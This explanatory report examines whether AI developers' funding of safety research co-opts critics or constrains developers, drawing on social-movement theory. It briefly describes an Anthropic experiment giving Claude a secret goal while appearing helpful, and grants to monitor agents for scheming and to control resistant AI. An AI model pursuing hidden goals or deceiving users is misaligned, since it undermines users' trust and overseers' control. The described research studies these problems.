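# Industry-Funded AI Safety Research: Co-optation or Constraint on Developers?

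## How AI developers pay for safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of it is technical work on models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers test what a model can do, try to make it misbehave (red-teaming), examine its internal workings (interpretability) and look for ways to make it do what people intend (alignment). The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, a job advertisement for someone to award safety grants, describes the field similarly.

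AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, employ many safety researchers and support many others. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Observers disagree about whether this support co-opts critics or constrains developers. Co-optation means giving critics a place, recognition or money in a way that reduces their opposition without granting what they asked for, as when a company hires a prominent critic who then goes quiet while the company carries on as before. Constraint means making a developer take a decision that it would not otherwise have taken and that leaves it worse off in some way, as when a company holds back a profitable product because its own safety staff found a danger in it. Under these definitions, one payment can have both effects.

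Both sides often appeal to safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them.

### How the research moved inside the companies

AI safety research began among people who feared what AI might become. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and wrote about machines that might keep improving themselves until they threatened human survival. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened an AI safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016.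 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought this work "very fringe".

From the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people concerned about AI safety more money, research time and prestige than universities could. OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that a company had to build advanced models itself to lead on safety, and that theory and papers alone were not enough, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023).

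Vox also described an experiment that illustrates this reasoning. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to serve the user. The team would then apply the standard training methods to see whether the deception persisted. This work requires a model good enough to deceive people and the means to retrain it. A chatbot subscription doesn't provide access to the model's inner workings or the computing power for retraining.

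Few outsiders can build a leading AI model themselves. Transformer reported that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also keep their best models closed. Krueger said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced systems, but some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

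In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs the largest models and a great deal of computing. It acknowledges that they have no advantage in many other kinds of useful research, and it is helping to pay for outside work in areas such as game theory and computational complexity. Researchers therefore need access to developers' resources most for experiments on the newest models, and much less for theory.

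American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so nonprofits outside the AI developers, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, rely mostly on private donors.

### In-house teams

Developers pay for safety research most directly by hiring researchers and giving them computing power. Anthropic reported that during a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In its draft prospectus for investors, the company gave no total for safety spending but acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled staff.

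Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Six per cent of that is about $540 million. If the July week was typical, safety computing cost less than this over the six months, because the $8.95 billion includes the cost of running Claude for customers. This rough estimate excludes salaries and relies on the company's own view of what counts as safety.

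### Grants, fellowships and pooled funds

Developers also give money to outside researchers, sometimes through a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies and several philanthropies have put more than $10 million into a pooled fund that opened in October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but the Forum itself took over when Meridian announced its closure in June 2025.

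In December 2025 the fund named 11 recipients from over 100 proposals, awarding a little more than $5 million in total, or roughly half a million dollars each. The recipients listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include Apollo Research, for tools that monitor AI agents for signs of scheming, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

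OpenAI granted $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund created and directed by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI says its money has no influence on the selection process. The fund totalled over £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

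On 12 November 2026, OpenAI announced its most recent grant, a smaller one of $2 million for a research network on AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

Much larger sums may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026 (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research. By mid-2026 it was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads that programme.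 He lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberdefence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He does not say how much goes to each, so it is unclear whether research on models gets a small share or most of the money.

AI developers pay individual researchers through fellowships. OpenAI's fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. Each fellow must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) noted that Anthropic has a similar programme, whose participants usually publish their results.

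One commercial arrangement is much larger than these grants. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years.

### Model access and computing credits

A developer can also help researchers without sending them money, by letting them use its models for free or giving them credits to spend on its computing services. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics, such as training a model to defend computer systems without making it better at attacking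 them, but also invites other proposals.

Researchers can have different levels of access to a model. The public version lets them ask questions and read the answers. Deeper access might include the model's internal workings, unreleased versions, or conversations with the people who trained it. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its public models but cannot access its internal systems. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give its safety grantees "AI resources" as well as money.

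Philanthropists can replace some of this help. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. But donors cannot buy permission to examine a model that its developer keeps private. Access dependence is reliance on a company's permission to see its models, data or staff, whether or not the company also pays. Even METR, an evaluator that refuses developers' money, is dependent in this way.

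### Wealth from company shares

The largest sums come from the rising value of the developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price, counting all the shares it may still have to issue.

Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth around $75 billion at the listing price. The fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary. The board may give it a further 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to disclose. The fund may give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, but Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to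 new 'public benefit fund'*.

The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic estimates that the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching programme together amount to roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion at the listing price. None of these promises reserves a particular amount for safety research, and people in the field already argue about which groups will benefit.

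Little of the money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reported. They could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance. The largest single release for existing shareholders, of up to 3 billion shares, will come by mid-May 2027. It is due after the first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

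In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth each year, charities of all kinds would receive about $37 billion a year. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) warned that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining AI companies falls too.

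### Philanthropists who hold stakes in developers

Some of the main donors to outside safety groups were also early investors in the companies those groups study. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of the work of Coefficient Giving. The organization, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In November 2025, it gave Redwood Research about $36.6 million, one of its larger safety grants, for work on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist.

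Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that in 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. While the nonprofit holds the shares, it will have more to give away if their price rises. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

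Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made one of the first investments in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and has also given money to the AI Safety Fund.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tests models, is funded by a mix of these sources. It received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025. It has also worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it insists on full editorial independence over what it publishes. It holds part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

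## What social movement research means by co-optation

Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied how powerful organisations give positions and money to their critics. They don't all mean the same thing by "co-optation", and some describe cases in which the critics gained more than they lost.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the word its modern academic meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or survival.

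Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, control floods and make fertiliser in a poor part of the American South. A new agency with such wide powers had reason to fear local opposition. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, an approach they called "grass-roots".

Selznick argued that co-optation covered two practices. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible posts, duties and a share of the responsibility, but keeps the power to decide. The Tennessee Valley Authority's farm programme treated ordinary farmers this way. It encouraged them to form county associations, which handled fertiliser and made the programme look local, but the county agent, an official of the agricultural extension service, kept effective control.

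In informal co-optation, an organisation shares real power with a group strong enough to threaten it, usually without saying so publicly. For the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), that group consisted of the state agricultural colleges, their extension services and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farm lobby. The TVA put the colleges in charge of its farm programme. Harcourt Morgan, the TVA director who oversaw agriculture, had been president of one of them, the University of Tennessee.

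The colleges' allies inside the agency then changed its policy on matters well beyond fertiliser. The TVA had planned to buy and keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs, but it cut back its purchases because the agricultural staff disliked public ownership. The staff also resisted the Soil Conservation Service, a federal rival to the colleges. The farm programme did little for tenant farmers or black farmers. In exchange, the TVA got a strong defender in Congress.

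People often leave out this second half of the story when they use the word today. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's ideas, describes co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve their own. That description fits the county associations well, but it fits the colleges less well because the TVA gave up a land policy it had wanted. Informal co-optation can therefore amount to constraint, the opposite of what critics usually mean when they say a company has co-opted someone.

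If Selznick was right, an organisation gives real power only to people who can hurt it. A safety team whose resignation would embarrass an AI company, or leave it unable to finish a model, is somewhat like the colleges in the TVA case. A team that the company could replace within a month is closer to the county associations. The TVA case also shows that outsiders may constrain an organisation for their own benefit, as the Farm Bureau did when it got its way and left poorer farmers worse off.

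Later historical work makes the bargain look less orderly. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, treats political conflict and "ruthless domination" as critical events in the agency's development. The three directors fought each other for years, until President Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. Informal co-optation may have been partly a way for one faction to beat another by bringing in outside allies.

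### Gamson's four outcomes

Selznick studied one agency in depth. William Gamson, another American sociologist, wanted to know how often challengers get anything at all. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined 53 American groups that had challenged an opponent between 1800 and 1945. He included only groups that were trying to mobilise people who were not yet organised, and whose opponent was outside the group of people they spoke for.

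Gamson recorded two outcomes for each group. The first was acceptance, meaning the opponent came to treat the group as a legitimate spokesman for its constituents. An opponent could show this by consulting the group, negotiating with it, formally recognising it, or giving its members positions in the opponent's organisation. The second was new advantages, meaning the group's constituents received the kind of benefits the group had sought. The two outcomes give four combinations.

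| | Opponent accepted the group | Opponent did not accept the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Constituents gained new advantages** | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Preemption: 6 groups (11%) |
| **Constituents gained no new advantages** | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

Co-optation was the rarest result. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with only six of the 28 groups that didn't win acceptance. On these figures, a group whose opponent offers it acceptance should probably take it.

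The figures don't show that acceptance produced the benefits, though, because opponents may have accepted the groups that were already strong enough to win. Gamson also counted new advantages without requiring proof that the group had caused them. Anyone who says that a safety team has constrained an AI developer has to show that the team caused the developer to act differently.

Gamson's category also differs from everyday use, where saying that a company has co-opted its critics usually means that the critics have gone quiet. Gamson's table doesn't record this, so a group that won recognition but nothing else would count as co-opted even if it kept protesting.

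### What organisation does to a movement

Two years after Gamson's book, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward published *Poor People's Movements* (1977), which put the danger earlier in the process. They studied four American movements: unemployed workers and industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They argued that poor people win concessions through disruption such as strikes, riots, sit-ins and refusals to pay rent. In their view, periods of disruption are short, and organisers tend to use them to build permanent organisations with members, officers and budgets.

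A permanent organisation needs a steady income, and poor people can't provide much of it. Its leaders therefore turn to officials and donors, who are willing to help during unrest. The leaders begin to protect these relationships and to prefer meetings to disruption. When the unrest fades, the officials lose interest, and the organisation is left with little support and can no longer threaten disruption.

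The unemployed movement followed this course in Piven and Cloward's account. In the early 1930s, local groups stopped evictions and crowded into relief offices until they got help. The groups later merged into a national body, the Workers' Alliance, whose leaders lobbied in Washington and got on well with relief officials. The government cut relief anyway. Piven and Cloward knew the welfare rights movement at first hand, since they had urged organisers to flood welfare offices with claims. The organisers built the National Welfare Rights Organization instead, and it closed in 1975.

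In this theory, an organisation's need to survive is enough to make it more moderate, even if no one bribes it. The argument therefore applies to any nonprofit with paid staff, whoever its donors are.

Gamson's data suggest the opposite. Bureaucratic groups, with written rules and a division of labour, did better than informal ones on both of his outcomes. But the difference was larger for acceptance than for new advantages, so organisation seems to have helped groups more in gaining recognition than in winning what they wanted. His sample consisted of organised challengers, so it offers little evidence about the unorganised uprisings that Piven and Cloward thought were most effective.

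### Channeling by funders

Donors can also change a movement without changing its members' minds. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this possibility in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), a study of the American civil rights movement. They asked whether professional organisations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funding had then co-opted or channelled it. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they combined newspaper records of protests with data on grants.

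On the first question, Black communities mobilised before outside funding peaked, so foundations were responding to a movement that already existed.

On the second question, Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money channelled the movement. It went mainly to moderate organisations and to new ones with professional staff, which relied on lawsuits, lobbying and voter registration. These groups grew while those that organised protests struggled. The professionals were also useful, because somebody had to make sure that officials obeyed the new civil rights laws. Jenkins and Eckert did not blame the grants alone for the movement's decline, which had other causes, such as white opposition and disputes over strategy.

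Channeling is hard to detect by looking at one grantee at a time. Each organisation may hold the same beliefs as before and honestly report that no donor ever told it what to do. The change is visible only across the whole field, as some groups grow and others close. In AI safety, a donor who funds technical work on models but never public campaigns could therefore reshape the field without directing any grantee.

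### Movement capture

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist at the University of Washington, defines movement capture as the process by which private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organisations. Capture is more direct than channeling, which changes which groups thrive, because it changes what a particular group works on.

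Francis asks why the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) shifted its focus from racial violence to education. In 1916 it mounted the largest campaign in history against lynching and mob violence. It organised mass demonstrations, pressed Congress for an anti-lynching law and won a landmark criminal procedure case in the Supreme Court. After 1930 it turned to segregated education, and that work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

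Francis puts much of the responsibility on the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund after its benefactor, Charles Garland. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no prospect of large donations for its work against lynching. The Garland Fund then offered the biggest donation the organisation had ever received, on condition that it pursue education. Francis read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and recorded how often they dealt with violence, labour, education and voting. She also compared the NAACP's archive with the fund's, because the fund's papers alone made the relationship look more harmonious than she believes it was.

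Francis predicts that funders have the most leverage early in an organisation's life when funders are scarce, or when its finances are very unstable. Small AI safety nonprofits that rely on a few private donors meet some of these conditions.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes her account. He argues that the NAACP's leaders subtly co-opted the fund's resources for an agenda they already had, in an exchange summarised in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020). The fund was an unusual donor. Garland did not want his inheritance, and *Garland's Million* (Witt, 2022) describes how Roger Baldwin, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the novelist Upton Sinclair urged him to accept it and give it to a board of advisers. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP in the 1920s, was a member of the fund's board.

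The board minutes can show that the NAACP's priorities changed but not who changed them, because a funder that redirects a group and a group that finds a funder for its existing plans can leave very similar records. To tell these cases apart, it helps to have evidence of what the group intended before the money came and what it would have done with a gift that had no conditions. Francis has the stronger argument on the second point, since the NAACP was seeking money to fight lynching and couldn't find it.

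### How regulatory capture differs

Francis took the word "capture" from economics, where it usually refers to regulators. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by using licences to keep out competitors. A captured regulator uses its legal power over an industry to serve that industry.

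Co-optation differs from regulatory capture in that the critics have no legal authority. They have expertise, members, a reputation or the ability to make trouble, and the organisation they criticise takes them in to deal with the pressure they can apply. A developer's safety team can't fine its employer or order it to withdraw a product, so it has no regulatory power for the company to capture. A government agency with authority over AI would have that power. An outside evaluator falls between the two, depending on whether a law gives its findings any force.

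Co-optation and regulatory capture also call for different remedies. Governments can counter regulatory capture by limiting officials' moves into industry jobs, publishing records of meetings with lobbyists and funding agencies from taxes. These measures do little to address the co-optation of a critic who works openly for the company.

Co-optation and capture can occur together. When the TVA shared power with the Farm Bureau, it co-opted a group that could have threatened it. To a tenant farmer, the same arrangement meant that a private lobby had captured part of a public agency.

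### Co-optation in stages

A movement can also lose its purpose gradually, with no single moment when anyone sells out. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied community mediation in the United States, which began in the late 1970s. Its supporters thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive. They wanted trained volunteers to help neighbours settle disputes, and hoped to promote social justice and give communities control over how they handled conflict.

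Over the next 25 years, mediation became part of the system it was meant to replace. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages, each with several steps, and describe different degrees of co-optation along the way. Courts had reason to like mediation because it could settle cases cheaply, but they had much less reason to want local control or social justice. An institution can adopt a movement's technique and vocabulary while leaving out the purpose the technique was supposed to serve.

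A stage model is useful because each step may be sensible on its own. A mediation centre that accepts cases from a court can help more people, and one that accepts the court's money can pay its staff. The problem arises when the centre can no longer refuse the cases or the money. The comparable worry in AI safety is that developers adopt tests and safety vocabulary but leave out the idea that a bad result should stop a release. Someone who looked only at the early stages would see successful co-operation, and might be right, because some movements go no further. We can't estimate how many from a model built on one movement.

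### Inclusion as a route to influence

Sociologists use "institutionalisation" to mean a movement's shift towards routine methods and a settled place in public life. Co-optation is one form of it. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) lists co-optation, success and going mainstream as separate reasons why movements decline. Minkoff (1995) distinguishes protest, which uses means outside established institutions, from advocacy, which uses routine means to influence the people who run those institutions. The NAACP was an advocacy organisation by this standard, and few people would say it had given up its cause.

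Some insiders get results by working with outsiders. Lee Ann Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010) studied feminists who worked for the American federal government. In the mid-1960s the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was doing little to enforce the new ban on sex discrimination at work. Frustrated staff encouraged the writer Betty Friedan and others to create an outside pressure group, and they founded the National Organization for Women in 1966. It picketed the commission's offices the next year. In 1968 the commission ruled against advertising men's and women's jobs separately.

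The staff had jobs and information but very little power, and they became more effective once an outside group could embarrass their employer. Without that group, the same people on the same salaries might well have been remembered as co-opted. So a researcher inside an AI company may depend for influence on critics who refuse to work there.

Herbert Haines found a related pattern in the finances of the civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he examined the outside income of seven organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups such as the National Urban League received far more as other activists became more militant. *Organizational Issues* gives the standard interpretation, that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which became one of the most radical groups, lost much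 of its outside support in the late 1960s.

Haines called this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals make moderates look reasonable, and people in power hurry to deal with the moderates. The effect can also be negative, when the public blames a whole movement for what its most extreme members do. His funding figures alone can't show that militancy caused the donations, since sympathy for civil rights was also rising during part of this period.

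Haines studied largely the same funding as Jenkins and Eckert. Foundations frightened by radicals gave money to moderates, which strengthened the moderates and shifted the movement towards them. If this eventually leaves the radicals without resources, the moderates lose the pressure that made them worth funding.

### When elites prefer independent critics

Most of this research assumes that powerful organisations want to co-opt their critics. Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, has questioned this assumption in several works, including *Cooptation and non-cooptation* (2019). He and Bo Bengtsson define co-optation as absorbing opponents through apparently co-operative practices without giving them any new advantages. The opponents then lose their credibility as independent actors and become politically irrelevant.

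Co-opting a critic can leave an organisation without the legitimacy it wants. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson argue that legitimacy has to come from somebody whom others regard as independent, so praise from a critic the organisation visibly controls gives it no legitimacy. Such an organisation does better to protect the critic's autonomy, and they believe this situation is common. *Power Games* (Holdo 2020) extends the argument to three phases of dealings between elites and movements: preparation, the setting of terms, and confrontation. In each phase, elites choose between co-optation and conditional co-operation according to whether legitimacy would help them reach their goals. Holdo assumes, for the sake of argument, that elites care only about keeping power.

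Holdo's main fieldwork was in Rosario, Argentina, where residents help decide how the city spends part of its budget. He interviewed 32 members of the local councils that develop proposals and 27 politicians and officials, and he observed 21 council meetings. People who join such schemes on the organizers' terms can still challenge those terms, and Holdo later concluded that the design of a scheme matters less than whether people use it to renegotiate what democracy means in practice.

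This reasoning applies fairly directly to safety testing. An AI developer that wants customers and governments to believe its safety claims has a reason to want evaluators they trust, and so not to interfere with those evaluators. But if outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator is independent, the developer can control the evaluator and still gain legitimacy. The incentive to protect critics is therefore strongest when outsiders can inspect contracts, funding and publication rights. It weakens if the developer no longer needs anyone's approval.

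### A safety team in Gamson's table

A made-up case shows how much these classifications depend on particular facts. Suppose ten researchers campaign against an AI company, demanding that it hold back each new model until outside evaluators have tested whether it helps amateurs make dangerous viruses. The company hires all ten as its biosecurity team and gives their leader a seat on the committee that approves releases.

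So far the team has some claim to acceptance. Gamson counted positions inside the opponent's organisation as acceptance only if the people who took them still represented their group. The ten biologists meet that test if they can still press the campaign's demand and everyone knows it, but not if they must drop the campaign and do only the work their manager assigns. In that case the company has hired them as staff without accepting any of them as a spokesman.

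When the next model is ready, the outside tests need another three months. The leader asks for a delay, but the company releases the model on the date it had always planned. If this keeps happening, the team is a case of co-optation. If the company instead waits for the results and loses customers to a rival in the meantime, the case moves to full response.

Now suppose the company never hires or meets the campaigners but announces and follows its own rule that outside tests must come before a release. This is preemption, because the public gets the protection the campaigners wanted while the campaigners gain no standing. If the company ignores them and they give up, the result is collapse. A team that the company first accepted can also end in collapse if the company dissolves it and keeps releasing models without the tests.

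The reason for the delay also matters. If a chip shortage would have held up the release for three months anyway, the public still gets the tests, which could count as a new advantage in Gamson's table, but the team has not constrained the developer.

Whether the arrangement counts as co-optation can depend on the original demand, even when every other fact stays the same. If the ten had asked the company to stop building more powerful models altogether, a three-month wait would look like a small concession that helped keep them quiet. Two observers who agree on everything that happened inside the company could reasonably disagree about whether the arrangement was co-optation or a success.

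Co-optation is also harder to judge while a challenge is still under way. Gamson studied challenges that had ended decades earlier. A safety team that has lost its first five arguments might win the sixth, over a model that really is dangerous, or it might by then have lost the standing to object. Observers can't tell which until that case arises.

### Where the theories fit badly

The table applies to challengers that started outside the organizations they opposed, but many safety researchers began their work inside the AI industry. Anthropic's founders, for example, started their own developer, so no opponent took them in. Gamson would have excluded them from his sample, because he required a group's opponent to lie outside its own constituency.

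Goal displacement, an older idea in sociology, is a better fit for companies founded to make AI safer. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that leaders of socialist parties came to value the party's survival above the revolution they had created it to pursue. Selznick was similarly concerned with whether an organisation's means stay connected to its ends. For a company founded to make AI safer, this suggests comparing its present decisions with its founders' early commitments, since it never had a list of outside demands to grant or refuse.

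Many employees fit neither pattern. A graduate who joins a developer to work on interpretability may have no quarrel with the company and no demands of it. Calling such a person co-opted assumes they would otherwise have become a critic, which is sometimes true but usually hard to establish. The theories are a much better fit for campaigners who want laws, which developers can't drop on their own. These campaigners have a demand, people they hope to mobilise, and an opponent they did not help to create.

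## The case that developers' money absorbs their critics

People who campaign for binding limits on AI, meaning rules a company cannot drop on its own, often say that developers have absorbed the people who ought to oppose them. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause development of the most powerful systems. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that technical safety researchers now either work for the companies or need their permission to look at their models.

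Scholars of AI ethics had made a similar complaint about universities several years earlier. Meredith Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power held by a few large companies, so universities that wanted to study AI depended on those companies. She compared their influence to the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

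The position amounts to this argument:

1. AI developers hire or fund many of the people who are most worried about AI.
2. These people and their organisations come to depend on the developers for income, access to models or standing among their colleagues.
3. The people who give out the money prefer work that is compatible with continued AI development.
4. Developers gain legitimacy and recruits from their association with respected safety researchers.
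5. As a result, fewer people are left who are able and willing to demand a halt.

The argument can hold even if everyone acts in good faith. A researcher can take a job to make AI safer, and a donor can give to the best work they know of. Elmore judges people's motives more harshly than the argument requires. All five statements are empirical, and the last follows from the others only with further assumptions about what the recruits would otherwise have done.

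### From company wealth to the company's overseers

The newest version of the argument concerns donations by AI company staff. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that urges people to direct their money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Effective altruists made AI safety one of their main causes, and some of them joined or founded AI companies. Anthropic's newly rich staff have promised donations, and the likely recipients include groups that examine Anthropic.

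Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims, Transformer reported. Under the framework, such reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no shares could still depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

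Effective altruists pride themselves on measuring results. A charity that hands out malaria nets can estimate how many deaths it prevents, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research group has prevented. Donors therefore rely on expert judgement, and many of the experts work at AI companies or at groups with the same donors. As a result, a shared mistake could go uncorrected for a long time.

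Anthropic employs thousands of people, and some of them may well give to its critics. The argument holds if enough of them agree on what to fund. Some agreement is likely, because they share an employer, friends, philanthropic advisers and a financial interest in the company. Governments and foundations with no link to the industry could dilute the employees' influence if they gave enough.

### Capture as lost capacity

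Some proponents of this argument consider an organisation captured once its funding compromises its ability to produce findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if it has never suppressed anything. If a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs, for example, the arrangement is faulty even when the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute would struggle to report that a drug had failed.

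Other definitions are based on results. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation so that the rules put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

Suppose two outside evaluators test the same model and correctly report that it is safe. One gets a tenth of its income from the developer's shareholders, and the other gets nearly all of its income from them. The public has lost nothing so far, so neither evaluator is captured under a definition based on results. Under the capacity definition, the second is captured, because a damaging report would probably put it out of business. This matters when a dangerous model arrives, because outsiders will have less reason to believe the second evaluator if it reports that the model is safe.

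The capacity definition allows early warning, but it applies very widely. An organisation that depends on donations from people who want to halt AI would also find it hard to announce that a model was safe. Google has defended itself with this reasoning. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the company questioned a watchdog group's critical research because Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google, had funded it.

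Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. One example is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry. They found that it was largely silent about ethical problems its funders cause, but accepted that the funding might not be the reason. Under the capacity definition, the reason matters less than whether the institute could afford to lose the money.

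Disclosure is a weak remedy because a note at the end of a paper tells readers who paid but doesn't protect the researchers if they anger a donor. The Abdallas favour ending or sharply reducing the financial ties.

### Absorbing people

The simplest form of the argument is that developers hire their critics. *Have we already lost*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the AI safety community's talent, weighted by skill, up from a plurality in 2024. The essay says the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". One reader called this an exaggeration because many safety organisations exist elsewhere. Another found it plausible that only Anthropic and its close partners had much influence on technical work, but thought this was false of governance, policy and public opinion. The estimate also depends on how the essay's author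 weighs skill.

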